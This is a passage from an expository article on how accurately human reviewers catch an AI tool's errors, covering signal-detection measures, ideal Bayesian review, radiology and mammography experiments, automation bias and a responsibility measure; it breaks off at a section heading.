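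The conversion requires the radiologist's accuracy on the scans the AI gets right and, separately, on those it gets wrong. Her overall accuracy isn't enough. Suppose the AI is right on 900 of 1,000 scans and her unaided accuracy is 80%. If she is equally accurate on both groups, her independent check will find 80% of the AI's errors. But she could also reach 80% overall by being right on 84% of the scans the AI gets right and 44% of those it gets wrong. Her check would then find only 44% of its errors. People and AI systems often find the same cases hard, so an organisation that assumes an 80% accurate expert will catch 80% of errors may greatly overestimate how many will be caught.

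A reviewer who takes the AI's record into account can do better. In the table below, a strict reviewer rejects answers readily, like the radiologist who is 80% accurate on both groups, while a lenient reviewer rejects an answer only when she has strong evidence against it.

| 1,000 scans, AI right on 900 | Strict reviewer | Lenient reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong AI answers rejected | 80 of 100 (80%) | 50 of 100 (50%) |
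| Right AI answers rejected | 180 of 900 (20%) | 27 of 900 (3%) |
| Right answers after review | 720 + 80 = 800 | 873 + 50 = 923 |
| Final accuracy | 80.0% | 92.3% |

The strict reviewer finds 30 more errors than the lenient one, but she turns 153 more right answers into wrong ones. Compared with accepting every answer, which would have given 90% accuracy, the strict reviewer makes the results much worse and the lenient one makes them slightly better.

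Review beats the AI alone when (1 − q)·e is greater than q·r, or in other words when:

e ÷ r > q ÷ (1 − q)

If the AI is right on 900 cases and wrong on 100, the right-hand side is 9. The strict reviewer's ratio is 4, which is too low, while the lenient reviewer's is about 16.7, which is high enough. The required ratio rises steeply as the AI improves. If the AI is right 99% of the time, a reviewer who catches half its errors must reject fewer than about one in 200 of its right answers to exceed the required ratio.

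Sensitivity explains little of the gap between these two reviewers. The strict reviewer has a d′ of 1.68 and the lenient reviewer 1.88. Their response biases differ far more, with c values of 0 and 0.94 respectively. If the strict reviewer kept her d′ but adopted the lenient reviewer's bias, she would catch only about 46% of the errors but reject under 4% of the right answers, raising her final accuracy to about 91.2%.

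Which reviewer is more accurate can depend on how often the AI is right. Suppose the AI is right on only 600 of the 1,000 scans and the reviewers' rates stay the same. The strict reviewer still ends at 80%, but the lenient reviewer drops to 78.2%. Experimenters often include many AI errors so that they have enough to study, and such a test could favour the reviewer who would do worse with the real tool. They can use the formula to recalculate final accuracy for the real error rate, but only if people's behaviour stays the same, which it may not. Schoeffer and colleagues cite an experiment by Dunning and colleagues in which people relied too much on a highly skilled AI and too little on a less skilled one.

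### Using direct judgement as a yardstick

The conversion also shows how seeing the AI's answer has changed a person's decisions. The radiologist who is right on 84% of the scans the AI gets right and 44% of those it gets wrong would, checking independently, have an error-detection rate of 44% and a false-rejection rate of 16%. If she instead rejects 30% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones in an actual review, she catches 14 fewer of the AI's 100 errors but wrongly rejects 99 fewer of its 900 right answers. Her final accuracy therefore rises from 80% to 88.5%. This is better than her accuracy alone but below the AI's 90%, so it is augmentation without synergy.

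A net change of this kind can also hide larger changes in both directions. Lehner and Yeo (2025), in *When is using AI the rational choice?*, recommend comparing each aided decision with what the same person would have decided unaided. Their illustrative figures for cancer diagnosis imply that a clinician finds 160 cancers per 1,000 patients with the AI and 145 without it. She finds 25 cancers because she uses the AI and misses ten because she uses it, for a net gain of 15.

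For the patients as a group, the net gain matters most. The hospital may see it differently, since a missed cancer often leads to an inquiry and a correct diagnosis hardly ever does. Lehner and Yeo suppose that inquiries would uncover 80% of the cancers missed because of the AI and 1% of those found because of it. With the costs they assign to blame and lawsuits, a hospital could rationally refuse a tool that improves its diagnoses. The numbers are invented, but a hospital could not detect this problem from an accuracy score that gives the ten new misses and the 25 new finds equal weight.

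### Where the conversion fails

When a question has more than two possible answers, a reviewer can reject the AI's wrong answer and still choose another wrong one. For example, suppose the AI is wrong on a set of four-option questions, and a person answers half of them correctly and spreads their mistakes evenly over the three wrong options. They will pick the AI's answer on about 17% of these questions. An experimenter who counts rejections would therefore report that the person detects about 83% of the AI's errors, although they correct only 50%.

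Final accuracy then depends on a further quantity, the share s of rejected errors that the reviewer replaces with the right answer:

final accuracy = q·(1 − r) + (1 − q)·e·s

Suppose the AI is right on 90% of cases, and reviewers who override a wrong output replace it with the right answer 60% of the time. Review then beats the AI alone only if reviewers override wrong outputs at more than 15 times the rate at which they override right ones. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) suggests that tests record whether people detect bad outputs, whether they intervene, and whether their overrides are accurate.

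Detection can be partly luck, since someone who distrusts everything will reject some errors. *Beyond Accuracy* checks for this by recording whether the overseer named the criterion that the wrong recommendation violated. The same check would help with human reviewers, especially when they have to write the correction.

Edits to long answers are hard to score for a different reason, which is that a reviewer may correct some mistakes and miss others. Suppose an AI drafts a discharge letter with three mistakes and the doctor corrects one. A simple count would credit her with detecting a wrong answer, although the letter still has two mistakes. Scoring each statement separately is fairer, but it doesn't cover omissions. If the draft leaves out an allergy, there is no statement for her to reject, so the scorer needs a list of what the letter should have contained.

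Judgements of amount have no natural line between right and wrong, so an error-detection rate depends on how far off you decide the AI's estimate must be to count as wrong. It is usually better to measure the average size of people's errors before and after they see the AI's estimate. Suppose a doctor estimates that a bleed will grow by 6 millilitres, sees the AI's estimate of 10 and changes hers to 9. Her weight of advice is 0.75, because she moved three of the four millilitres towards the AI's estimate, but if the true growth is 7, her error has doubled from 1 millilitre to 2.

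### Recognising errors in teaching videos

One recent experiment measured both how well people recognised an AI's errors and how good their final scores were. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) asked 12 people with teaching experience to rate 12 teaching videos from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. The experts first rated every video without AI, then saw an AI's score and reasons for each rating, said how far they agreed, and could revise their own score. Dong and colleagues had replaced some of the AI's scores with false ones at least two points away. They warned the experts that the AI could be wrong but didn't mention the planted errors.

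The experts were fairly good at recognising the planted errors. Their average agreement, also on a scale from 1 to 5, was 2.73 for the 26 valid planted errors and 3.85 for sound AI scores. In a random pair of one planted error and one sound score, the expert agreed less with the planted error about 77% of the time. If an agreement of 1 or 2 counts as an objection, the experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the sound scores. They caught 29% of the errors that were two points off and 55% of those four points off.

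Experts changed their own rating 21% of the time when the AI's score was a planted error and 17% of the time when it was sound. These revision rates imply a d′ of about 0.15, compared with about 1.1 from the agreement ratings. A researcher who looked only at revisions might conclude that the experts could barely tell good scores from bad.

That conclusion would be mistaken, because the experts had already given their own ratings. An expert who thinks the AI's score is wrong can reject it by leaving her rating alone, so recognising an error without revising is often the right response. Only 17% of the revisions made in response to planted errors, about 11 ratings out of 312, moved towards the false score and away from the reference score. The missed opportunity was with the sound AI scores, which could have improved the experts' ratings but mostly didn't. In a workplace where the AI's score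 stands unless someone changes it, leaving it alone would mean accepting it, and a 44% detection rate would let most of the planted errors through.

When Dong and colleagues left the AI's scores unaltered, the experts' average error fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points after they saw those scores. No group rated the videos a second time without AI, so practice may explain some of the gain. The experts' ratings also became more alike. Dong and colleagues treat this as independent evidence that the AI helped, because agreement between experts doesn't depend on the reference scores. But it is weak evidence of accuracy, because people who see the same AI score may give more similar ratings whether or not that score is right.

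### When the true answer is in doubt

The size of that improvement also depends on who decides the true answer. In the main analysis, a researcher set the reference scores after considering the experts' ratings, their discussion and the AI's comments. When Dong and colleagues used reference scores drawn only from the experts' blind ratings, the improvement shrank from 0.14 points to between 0.05 and 0.10. The AI's own average error was 0.55 against the researcher's scores and 0.85 against the experts' consensus. The median expert's error against the same consensus was 0.87, so by that standard the AI was about as accurate as a typical expert.

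A reference that leaves out the AI can still be unfair. One biology video placed the copying of DNA in the wrong phase of cell division, and all 12 experts first rated the explanation as essentially correct. The AI flagged the mistake. Scoring against those experts' consensus would penalise the AI for being right, along with any reviewer it persuaded. For factual questions, a reference independent of both the experts and the AI, such as a textbook or a later scan, avoids this problem.

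In other tasks, the person and the AI may not be answering the same question. Guerdan, Holstein and Wu note in *Under-reliance or misalignment?* that people reason about broad matters such as creditworthiness or disease, while AI models predict narrower outcomes. A loan officer might think a loan would leave an applicant in hardship and reject him, even though the AI rates him as likely to repay. If only repayment counts, she has rejected a correct AI answer. If the bank also cares about hardship, she may have made a better decision than the AI, and counting her rejection as under-reliance treats the AI as right by definition. A further problem is that courts and lenders observe some outcomes only for the people they release or lend to.

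This issue is most serious when reviewers check for fairness. Langer, Lazar and Baum point out that fairness has several definitions that cannot all hold at once. The same decisions by a reviewer could be very accurate at finding unfair outputs under one definition and inaccurate under another. An organisation can still measure her accuracy, but it must first choose and state a definition.

### What a fair comparison requires

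To compare direct judgement with review, an experimenter should use the same cases for both. If radiologists judge ordinary scans directly but review only scans that a tool has flagged, a difference in accuracy may come from the scans. The sample also needs enough AI errors. A tool that is right 95% of the time will make about five errors in 100 scans, and a reviewer who catches three of the five could have a true detection rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%. Adding errors helps, as long as the experimenter recalculates the result for the tool's usual error rate and allows for the fact that people may behave differently when errors are common.

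The people must be comparable too. Researchers can assign them at random to judge directly or to review, or have each person do both, with half starting with each task and enough time in between to forget the cases. Lehner and Yeo recommend having different clinicians read the same cases with and without AI. This prevents memory from affecting the results, but it can't show directly which decisions the AI changed, because no clinician decides the same case both ways.

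Asking people for a judgement before showing them the AI's answer reveals whether they change their own, which may be why 20 of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review used this method. But it tests people who have already committed to an answer. As Schoeffer and colleagues note, people may anchor on their first guess, and many real decisions involve no independent judgement before the AI's answer arrives. Experiments that use this method should include a control group that reconsiders its first answers without AI. The kind of participant also matters. Twenty of those 22 studies tested lay people or online workers, whose error-detection rates may be a poor guide to a radiologist's.

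Both groups also need the same evidence and the same time. If direct judges see the patient's notes and reviewers see only the scan and the AI's answer, the experiment measures the value of the notes. Organisations often adopt AI to save time, so a hospital can reasonably compare ten minutes of direct judgement with two minutes of review. The result may be what it needs to decide whether to buy the AI, but a lower score for review wouldn't show that people are worse at reviewing, because the reviewers had less time.

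Finally, the experimenter has to report the accuracy of the person alone, the AI alone and the reviewed result on these cases. If a radiologist scores 80% alone and the AI scores 90%, a reviewed accuracy of 88.5% is better than the radiologist's but worse than the AI's. Readers need all three figures to tell whether the reviewed result improves on the person, the AI or both. Langer, Lazar and Baum warn that such experiments take expertise and money and may need repeating when the system or its staff change. They therefore see a case for combining experiments with cheaper checklists, although a checklist can confirm only that a reviewer has had training about automation bias, not whether she catches any errors.

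## The most a reviewer can gain from seeing the AI's answer

A radiologist who reviews an AI tool's answers has all the information she would have when judging directly, plus the answers. If the answers are worthless, she can ignore them and decide as she would have alone. It seems to follow that review can never be less accurate than direct judgement, and that it will be more accurate whenever the answers add useful information.

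*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) compares real radiologists with an ideal Bayesian one, who revises the probability of a disease by as much as the evidence warrants. This ideal reviewer will sometimes give up a right answer because the AI has a wrong one, but on average she can't do worse by seeing its predictions.

The argument assumes that the reviewer weighs the AI's answer correctly against her own evidence, that she knows how reliable the AI is, and that reading its answer doesn't make her look less carefully at everything else. Most experiments find that people give the AI's answer the wrong weight. They are better at judging reliability, or at least at noticing which of two aids is more accurate. There is some evidence that reading the AI's answer does make people look less carefully at everything else.

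### Two thresholds instead of one

Someone judging directly needs only one cut-off for how much evidence is enough to report a bleed. A reviewer needs two, a lower one for when the AI reports a bleed and a higher one for when it doesn't. Psychologists call this the contingent criterion model.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 head scans show a bleed, and the tool flags 90 of them along with 45 of the 900 clear scans. Bleeds then outnumber clear scans by two to one among the flagged scans, and clear scans outnumber bleeds by 85.5 to one among the rest. If missing a bleed and reporting a false one are equally bad, the reviewer should report a bleed on a flagged scan unless her own evidence favours "no bleed" by more than two to one. On an unflagged scan, she should report a bleed only if her own evidence favours one by more than 85.5 to one. Without the tool, she would need evidence favouring a bleed by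 more than nine to one.

If a missed bleed is nine times as bad as a false alarm, all these thresholds fall by a factor of nine, but the ratio between the flagged and unflagged thresholds stays the same. Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, explain that this ratio depends only on how good the aid is, not on the reviewer's skill or how bad each kind of error is. The rule assumes that her evidence and the aid's are independent once the true answer is fixed. If they overlap, she should move her thresholds less.

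### The best combined sensitivity

How much a reviewer can gain from this rule depends on her own sensitivity and the aid's. For each pair of sensitivities, Meyer and Kuchar varied the aid's cut-off, gave the person the two ideal thresholds for it, and kept the highest combined d′. They then fitted a formula to the results:

best combined d′ = √(dH² + dA² − 0.3·dH·dA)

Here dH is the person's unaided sensitivity and dA is the aid's. The subtracted last term accounts for what the person loses because the aid gives only a yes or a no. Without that term, this would be the limit for two judges who share the full strength of their evidence.

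If the person and the aid both have a d′ of 1, the best combination of the two reaches about 1.3. If the person has a d′ of 1 and the aid has a d′ of 2, the best combination reaches about 2.06 (the formula, which is an approximation, gives 2.10), hardly more than the aid alone. The table shows the number of correct answers per 1,000 for these pairs, assuming that half the cases contain a signal and that both kinds of error are equally bad.

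| | Person at 1, aid at 1 | Person at 1, aid at 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 691 | 691 |
| Aid alone | 691 | 841 |
| Best possible review | 742 | 848 |
| Review with thresholds half as far apart as they should be | 731 | 823 |

Two equally accurate judges get 51 more answers right by combining their judgements, while the person at 1 adds only seven right answers to those of the aid at 2. The difference comes from the cases where the two disagree. When equals disagree, each is right half the time, so even moderately strong evidence on the person's side can be enough to decide the answer. The aid at 2 is right in about 70% of its disagreements with the person at 1, so she should overrule it only when her evidence is unusually strong.

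The ideal reviewer of this stronger aid overturns about 19 of its 159 wrong answers and 13 of its 841 right ones. She catches only 12% of the errors, yet rejecting more answers would lower her final accuracy. So a reviewer with a low detection rate may lack the evidence to do better, rather than being careless. If so, telling her to be more vigilant won't help.

Trusting the aid too little or too much can easily wipe out such a small gain. A person at 1 who moves her thresholds only half as far apart as she should gets 18 fewer right answers than if she had accepted everything from the aid at 2. When the person and the aid are equally good, the same mistake loses 11 of the 51 extra right answers. Too much trust does harm when the aid is weak. With an aid at 0.5, a person at 1 who moves her thresholds three times as far apart as she should gets about 669 right, compared with 691 alone.

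In this model, a reviewer who trusts the AI too little never does worse than she would unaided, though she can do worse than the AI. The argument that information can't hurt compares her results with and without the AI's answer, so too little trust doesn't contradict it.

Meyer and Kuchar think even their best cases are probably too optimistic, since people and aids often draw on related evidence. They also leave out effort, so an aid that doesn't improve accuracy may still be worth having if it makes the work easier.

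### Confidence that separates right answers from wrong ones

Many AI tools also report their confidence, which gives the reviewer more information than a yes or no. Li and Steyvers, in *The Importance of Metacognitive Sensitivity in Human-AI Decision-Making*, describe a 2022 analysis in which Steyvers and three colleagues worked out when a person and an AI can be more accurate together than either is alone. The gap between their accuracies has to fall within a range that depends on how strongly their confidence is correlated. If the two are unsure about the same cases, neither can help much where the other is weak.

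Li and Steyvers show that how well an AI's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones can matter more than its accuracy. Suppose a reviewer is right 80% of the time on every kind of case. If an AI is right 85% of the time and equally confident in all its answers, the best she can do is accept them all and score 85%. Another AI is right 80% of the time, but it marks half its answers as "sure" and gets 98% of those right, against 62% of the rest. If she accepts the "sure" answers and decides the other cases herself, she scores 89% with this less accurate AI.

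Li and Steyvers found real cases of this in a set of distorted photographs that 145 people and 20 versions of image-recognition models had sorted into categories. However, they combined the answers with a statistical rule, which chose the answer more likely to be right based on how often each person and each model was right at each level of confidence. A human reviewer has to estimate these rates, so the results show what reviewers could achieve with the confidence scores rather than what they achieve in practice.

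### How far people fall short of the ideal

People move their thresholds when an aid gives its answer, but usually not far enough. Meyer and Kuchar describe this pattern in several decades of experiments on listening, visual search and simulated factory inspection. However, people tend to follow an aid too much when it has little or no value. In some experiments, participants kept responding to a warning light that had no connection with the state of the system.

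*Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2017) measured the shortfall against seven models of how a person might combine two judgements. Participants decided whether an image of random dots was mostly blue or mostly orange. This was hard because each dot had only a 52% chance of being the dominant colour. They worked alone or with an aid that was right 93% of the time.

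If a person is right 80% of the time alone and the aid is right 93% of the time, the "best decides" model, in which the more accurate of the two settles every case, would give 93% accuracy. In "coin flip", the person settles disagreements at random, which would give 86.5%. In "probability matching", she defers to the aid 93% of the time, which would give about 92%. The two-threshold rule would give about 94%, so even the ideal reviewer would gain only about one percentage point over accepting all of the aid's answers.

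Participants' sensitivity was closest to that of the two least efficient of the seven models and well below the ideal. In two of the three experiments, the aid also showed how strong its evidence was. Participants did about as well without this information, although in theory it should have helped.

The strategy people were using is harder to identify. Bartlett and McCarley point out that anyone who tends to agree with an aid will seem to have two thresholds, even if she is deferring to it at random. The distinction matters in practice because better information about the aid might help a person who sets her thresholds badly, while a person who defers at random isn't using her own evidence to choose when to defer.

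Later work from the same university found that people waste more of an aid's potential benefit as the aid improves. In *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use*, a 2018 doctoral thesis, people did better with aids that were right 85% or 96% of the time than with one that was right 60% of the time, but they came closest to the ideal with the poorer aids. The ideal is easier to reach with a nearly useless aid, because the best strategy is to ignore it. *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection* (2021) reports the same pattern, and *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task* (2024) found similarly inefficient use of an aid when people had to decide whether two photographs showed the same face.

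### Radiologists reading chest X-rays

Students judging dots have little experience of the task and little at stake. Agarwal and colleagues tested 227 professional radiologists on X-rays from 324 past patients at Stanford's hospitals. The radiologists saw only the X-ray in some cases, while in others they also saw an AI's estimated probabilities of disease, the patient's clinical history, or both. The history contained the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results, none of which the AI had used. The AI was a 2019 image classifier trained on 224,316 X-rays.

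Of the radiologists, 159 saw each patient only once. Another 33 judged the same 60 patients under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between repeats so they would forget the cases. The remaining 35 judged 50 patients without the AI and then again with it. The last two groups let researchers compare a radiologist's judgements of the same X-ray with and without the AI.

Most of the conditions have no definitive test, so Agarwal and colleagues took the true answers from five experienced chest specialists. The specialists saw the X-ray and the history, and a condition counted as present if the average probability they gave it was above 50%. "Accuracy" here means agreement with those specialists, though the main results held under several other standards.

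The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. It scored 0.85 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Statistically combining its predictions with the radiologists' own judgements raised the score to 0.88, a small gain.

The radiologists fell short of this maximum, as seeing the AI's predictions didn't make them significantly more accurate. It did close about 18% of the average gap between their estimates and the AI's. Seeing the patient's clinical history reduced their average error by 4%. Radiologists took about 4% longer with the AI. Bonuses for accuracy didn't significantly change these effects.

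The average combines gains on some cases with losses on others. Radiologists improved when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and when they had been unsure themselves. They got worse when the AI's prediction was in the uncertain middle range and when they had been confident that nothing was there. An ideal reviewer would not have got worse in any of these groups of cases.

To find out why, Agarwal and colleagues modelled how each radiologist arrived at a final probability. They worked in odds, so that a probability of 20% becomes odds of one to four:

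log(final odds) = b × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + d × log(own odds)

For an ideal reviewer, b and d are both 1, and she counts only what the AI's evidence adds to her own. The estimates were 0.26 for b and 0.88 for d, so radiologists gave the AI's evidence much less weight than their own, which Agarwal and colleagues call *automation neglect*. In the best-fitting model, radiologists also treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray. The researchers call this *signal dependence neglect*, which in effect counts some of the evidence twice.

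Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of a condition at 20%, and the AI's prediction, taken by itself, multiplies the odds by eight. If the prediction is based entirely on evidence she hasn't considered, she should go up to 67%. If it is based only on a shadow she has already taken into account, she should stay at 20%. With the estimated weights, she goes to about 34% in both cases, too low in the first and too high in the second.

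Automation neglect alone could not explain why the AI sometimes made radiologists' decisions worse, because a radiologist who moves her estimate in the right direction but not far enough changes her decision only where an ideal reviewer would also have changed it. Double counting can move her estimate in the wrong direction. When the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%, radiologists on average raised their estimates, while the ideal reviewer would have lowered them. A prediction of 40% may be high for a rare condition but lower than one would expect from an X-ray that already looks suspicious.

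Agarwal and colleagues hadn't registered this modelling in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison of accuracy with and without the AI. Still, a model with both errors reproduces the pattern of gains and losses better than the alternatives they tried. The errors also need different remedies, because telling radiologists to trust the AI more might correct the low weight they give it but would make the double counting worse.

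Agarwal and colleagues also worked out who should decide each case, given how radiologists actually behave. Most cases were best left to the radiologist alone or the AI alone, and few to a radiologist who could see the AI's prediction. Showing radiologists the prediction would be the best choice for many more cases if they combined the evidence correctly.

The assumption that attention is free may also be wrong. *Does AI Crowd Out Context?*, a working paper, reports another analysis of radiologists who judged chest X-rays with and without AI predictions and clinical history. Without the AI, the history helped most in the cases where it was most valuable. With the AI, this pattern reversed, and radiologists engaged less with the history. Some reduction is rational, because a good reading of the image leaves less for the history to add, but the actual reduction was about 2.6 times the rational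 amount. Agarwal and colleagues found no significant effect of this kind on average accuracy, so the loss may be concentrated in the cases where the history matters most.

### How much of the outcome the reviewer determines

If an ideal reviewer of a very good AI hardly ever overrules it, she has little influence over the results, even though she has the final say on every case. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a way to measure that influence. They ask how uncertain the final decisions remain once you know what the AI answered:

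responsibility = H(X|Y) ÷ H(X)

X is the final decision and Y is the AI's answer. H(X) is the entropy of the decisions, which measures how unpredictable they are, and H(X|Y) is the entropy that remains when you know the AI's answer. If the person always does what the AI suggests, no entropy remains and her responsibility is 0. If her decisions are unrelated to its answers, her responsibility is 1. The ideal reviewer who overturned 32 of the stronger aid's 1,000 answers would score about 0.2.

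Douer and Meyer apply the measure to a weapon system whose operator can always overrule its choice of targets. They conclude that a person's share in the outcome is often low even when her formal role is major, so a policy of keeping a human in the loop doesn't guarantee meaningful control.

They then tested how large a share people actually take. In the first experiment in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019), 60 students played factory inspectors and judged from a rectangle's length whether an item was defective. The researchers set how much the lengths of good and defective items overlapped, which determined how well anyone could tell them apart by eye. Each student made 100 decisions with a weaker aid and 100 with a stronger one.

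| Person's d′ | Aid's d′ | Ideal responsibility | Actual responsibility | Best combined d′ | Actual combined d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 69% | 77% | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 2.3 | 12% | 46% | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| 2.3 | 1 | 87% | 85% | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| 2.3 | 2.3 | 47% | 60% | 3.0 | 2.6 |

Some of the shortfall in d′ may come from the difficulty of judging lengths by eye, because the figures for the person assume perfect measurement. But that can't explain why students with a d′ of 1 reached only 2.0 with an aid at 2.3. They would have done better to look only at the aid's red or green light. They moved their thresholds about half as far apart as they should have, and took almost four times the ideal share of the decision. They had noticed that this aid was the better one, but Douer and Meyer think they overestimated their own ability.

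In that condition, more human influence meant worse decisions. An organisation that wants its reviewers to have real influence may therefore have to accept less accurate decisions, unless it can give them better evidence. The ideal responsibility also depends on what the aid's designers prioritise. If the stronger aid puts avoiding missed defects above almost everything else, it also flags 65% of good items, and the ideal responsibility for a person at 1 rises from 12% to 73%.

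The measure has to be read alongside accuracy because it doesn't measure whether the person's influence is good. A reviewer who tossed a coin for every case would score 1. The measure can also miss careful work. If a radiologist and an AI each read every scan independently and were always right, their answers would always match, and her responsibility would be 0.

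## Accepting wrong answers

Even an ideal reviewer of a very good AI accepts most of its wrong answers. But people also accept wrong answers in cases they would have got right by direct judgement. Counting those errors requires measuring how people do on the same cases without AI, which several prominent experiments did not do.

In the last of three experiments in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, Vicente and Matute (2026) asked 243 people online to play clinicians diagnosing an invented disease from pictures of tissue. Each picture mixed dark and light cells, and the diagnosis depended only on which colour was more common. One group worked alone. Two others saw a simulated AI's diagnosis above each picture, and one of these had first read a warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. The AI was right on 50 of the 60 pictures and wrong on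 the other ten, which all had 60% dark cells.

| Share of pictures people got wrong | With AI, warned | With AI, not warned | Without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% dark cells (AI wrong) | 32% | 35% | 4% |
| 40% dark cells (AI right) | 5% | 3% | 13% |
| 60% dark cells, after the AI was switched off | 15% | 24% | 6% |

When the AI was wrong, people who saw its answers made the same mistake about a third of the time, while people working alone almost never did. The AI helped with the pictures that had 40% dark cells, but across all 60 pictures, people with the AI got roughly 6% wrong and people without it roughly 3%. More than 80% of the people with the AI said they had noticed errors, and as a group they estimated its error rate at about 20%, close to the true 17%.

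This task was so easy that few people would buy an AI for it. But Vicente and Matute argue that organisations also adopt AI to save time or staff, so AI can end up doing work that people do well without it.

Matching faces is harder. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, showed 94 people 192 pairs of photographs and asked whether each pair showed the same man. Participants judged a quarter of the pairs alone and the rest with predictions from Facenet, a face-recognition model that was right about 93% of the time. They were more accurate overall with the AI. But when its prediction was wrong, their accuracy was about 19 percentage points lower than when it was right, and lower than when they judged alone. Some of that drop may come from the photographs, because the AI erred on only 14 pairs, which may have been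 hard for everyone, while the figure for people alone covers all the pairs. The tissue experiment is better evidence that the AI caused the errors.

A reviewer may accept a wrong answer for several reasons. The answer may pull her own estimate towards it, or she may rely on it instead of looking for evidence herself. She may defer to its source, or she may have stopped checking. These often occur together, but a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

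### The pull of an answer already given

People's estimates tend to stay close to a figure they have just seen, which psychologists call *anchoring*. Suppose a doctor would, on her own, correctly estimate that a bleed has grown by 4 millilitres. Instead she sees the AI's estimate of 10, examines the scan, decides that 10 is too high and writes down 8. In a simple count, this would be a caught error, even though her figure still contains two thirds of the AI's error.

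An AI's figure is evidence, so moving towards it isn't a mistake in itself. It becomes a problem when the figure influences people more than they intend. Researchers can test for this by telling people to disregard the figure. Kokje and colleagues describe an earlier face-matching experiment in which Fysh and Bindemann told some participants to ignore an AI's predictions and others to attend to them. Both groups were more accurate when the prediction was right, so those told to ignore it apparently could not.

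People who judge without AI also anchor, on their own first impressions. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, lists anchoring and settling on a diagnosis too soon among the typical errors of unaided clinicians. But two unaided doctors will often start from different impressions, so a second opinion has a fair chance of exposing the first doctor's mistake. That chance is smaller if both have seen the same AI answer.

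People's tendency to follow an AI's answer can be hard to detect outside the laboratory. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial of PreA, a chatbot that supported real medical consultations. If doctors had been copying its assessments, their notes should have differed from those of doctors who worked without it. A classifier could barely tell the two sets apart, and the researchers found no significant differences in diagnosis, test ordering or treatment plans. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but weaker evidence about how doctors responded when the chatbot was wrong, because those cases could be too few to change the overall pattern.

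### An answer in place of a search

Automation bias leads a reviewer to look at less of the information, whereas anchoring can affect even a reviewer who looks at all of it. The idea of automation bias comes from research on aviation. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in medicine, quotes Skitka and colleagues' argument that automated cues make people less likely to look for other information or to process all the information they have. It also describes a study in which clinicians accepted a computer's wrong reading of a heart tracing in a quarter of cases. By 2012 there was enough medical evidence for Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt to publish a systematic review of automation bias in clinical decision support.

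The starkest figures come from a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which Sánchez describes in detail. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with a suggested rating beside each. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build confidence, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience gave the correct rating about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the inexperienced gave the correct rating 20% of the time, the moderately experienced 25% and the very experienced 46%. The radiological society RSNA, whose journal published the study, stressed in *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* that radiologists at every level of expertise were susceptible.

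These numbers show that radiologists can be misled, but not how often it happens in practice. The researchers wrote the "AI" suggestions themselves, and these were wrong far more often than the tools hospitals use. Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so nobody knows how many of the 12 the radiologists would have misrated without one.

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) dealt with two of these problems by using a commercial tool and comparing aided with unaided reading. Ten readers from Britain's breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI and then, six weeks later, with AI that marked suspicious regions. The researchers still chose many mammograms that the tool had got wrong, including 14 cancers it had missed and 14 healthy breasts it had flagged.

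| Median score on cases the AI got wrong | Alone | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers the AI missed: share detected | 71% | 39% |
| Healthy cases the AI flagged: share correctly cleared | 21% | 39% |

The AI reduced readers' accuracy when it marked nothing, because they then missed many cancers that they had found on their own. When it marked something harmless, they did better than they had alone, whereas simply following its marks would have made them do worse. Even without the AI, readers missed 29% of the cancers that it missed and wrongly recalled most of the healthy women it flagged, so they and the AI had trouble with many of the same cases.

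Eye-tracking gave some support to the idea that readers searched less. On the cancers the AI had missed, they fixed their gaze on 0.44 points per second with AI and 0.47 without it, a small change. But every reader used the AI second, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of the AI from the effect of the order. Both results in the table could also arise if readers became less willing to recall patients in the second round.

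According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the researchers want vendors to set their tools to miss as few cancers as possible, since readers may dismiss false flags. They also want no increase in the number of flags, because readers took 34 seconds to read a case with four or more flags and 25 seconds to read one with none. These aims conflict for any given tool, because lowering its threshold finds more cancers only by flagging more regions, so achieving both requires a better tool.

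Narrowing the search can also help. AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo* describes a 2025 study by Gommers and colleagues in which radiologists using AI looked more at suspicious regions and less at the rest of the breast. RSNA (2025) presented the same study as evidence that AI made them more accurate. A tool that usually points to the right place will improve results on average by directing attention there, but patients whose cancer is elsewhere will be worse off.

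### The authority of the source

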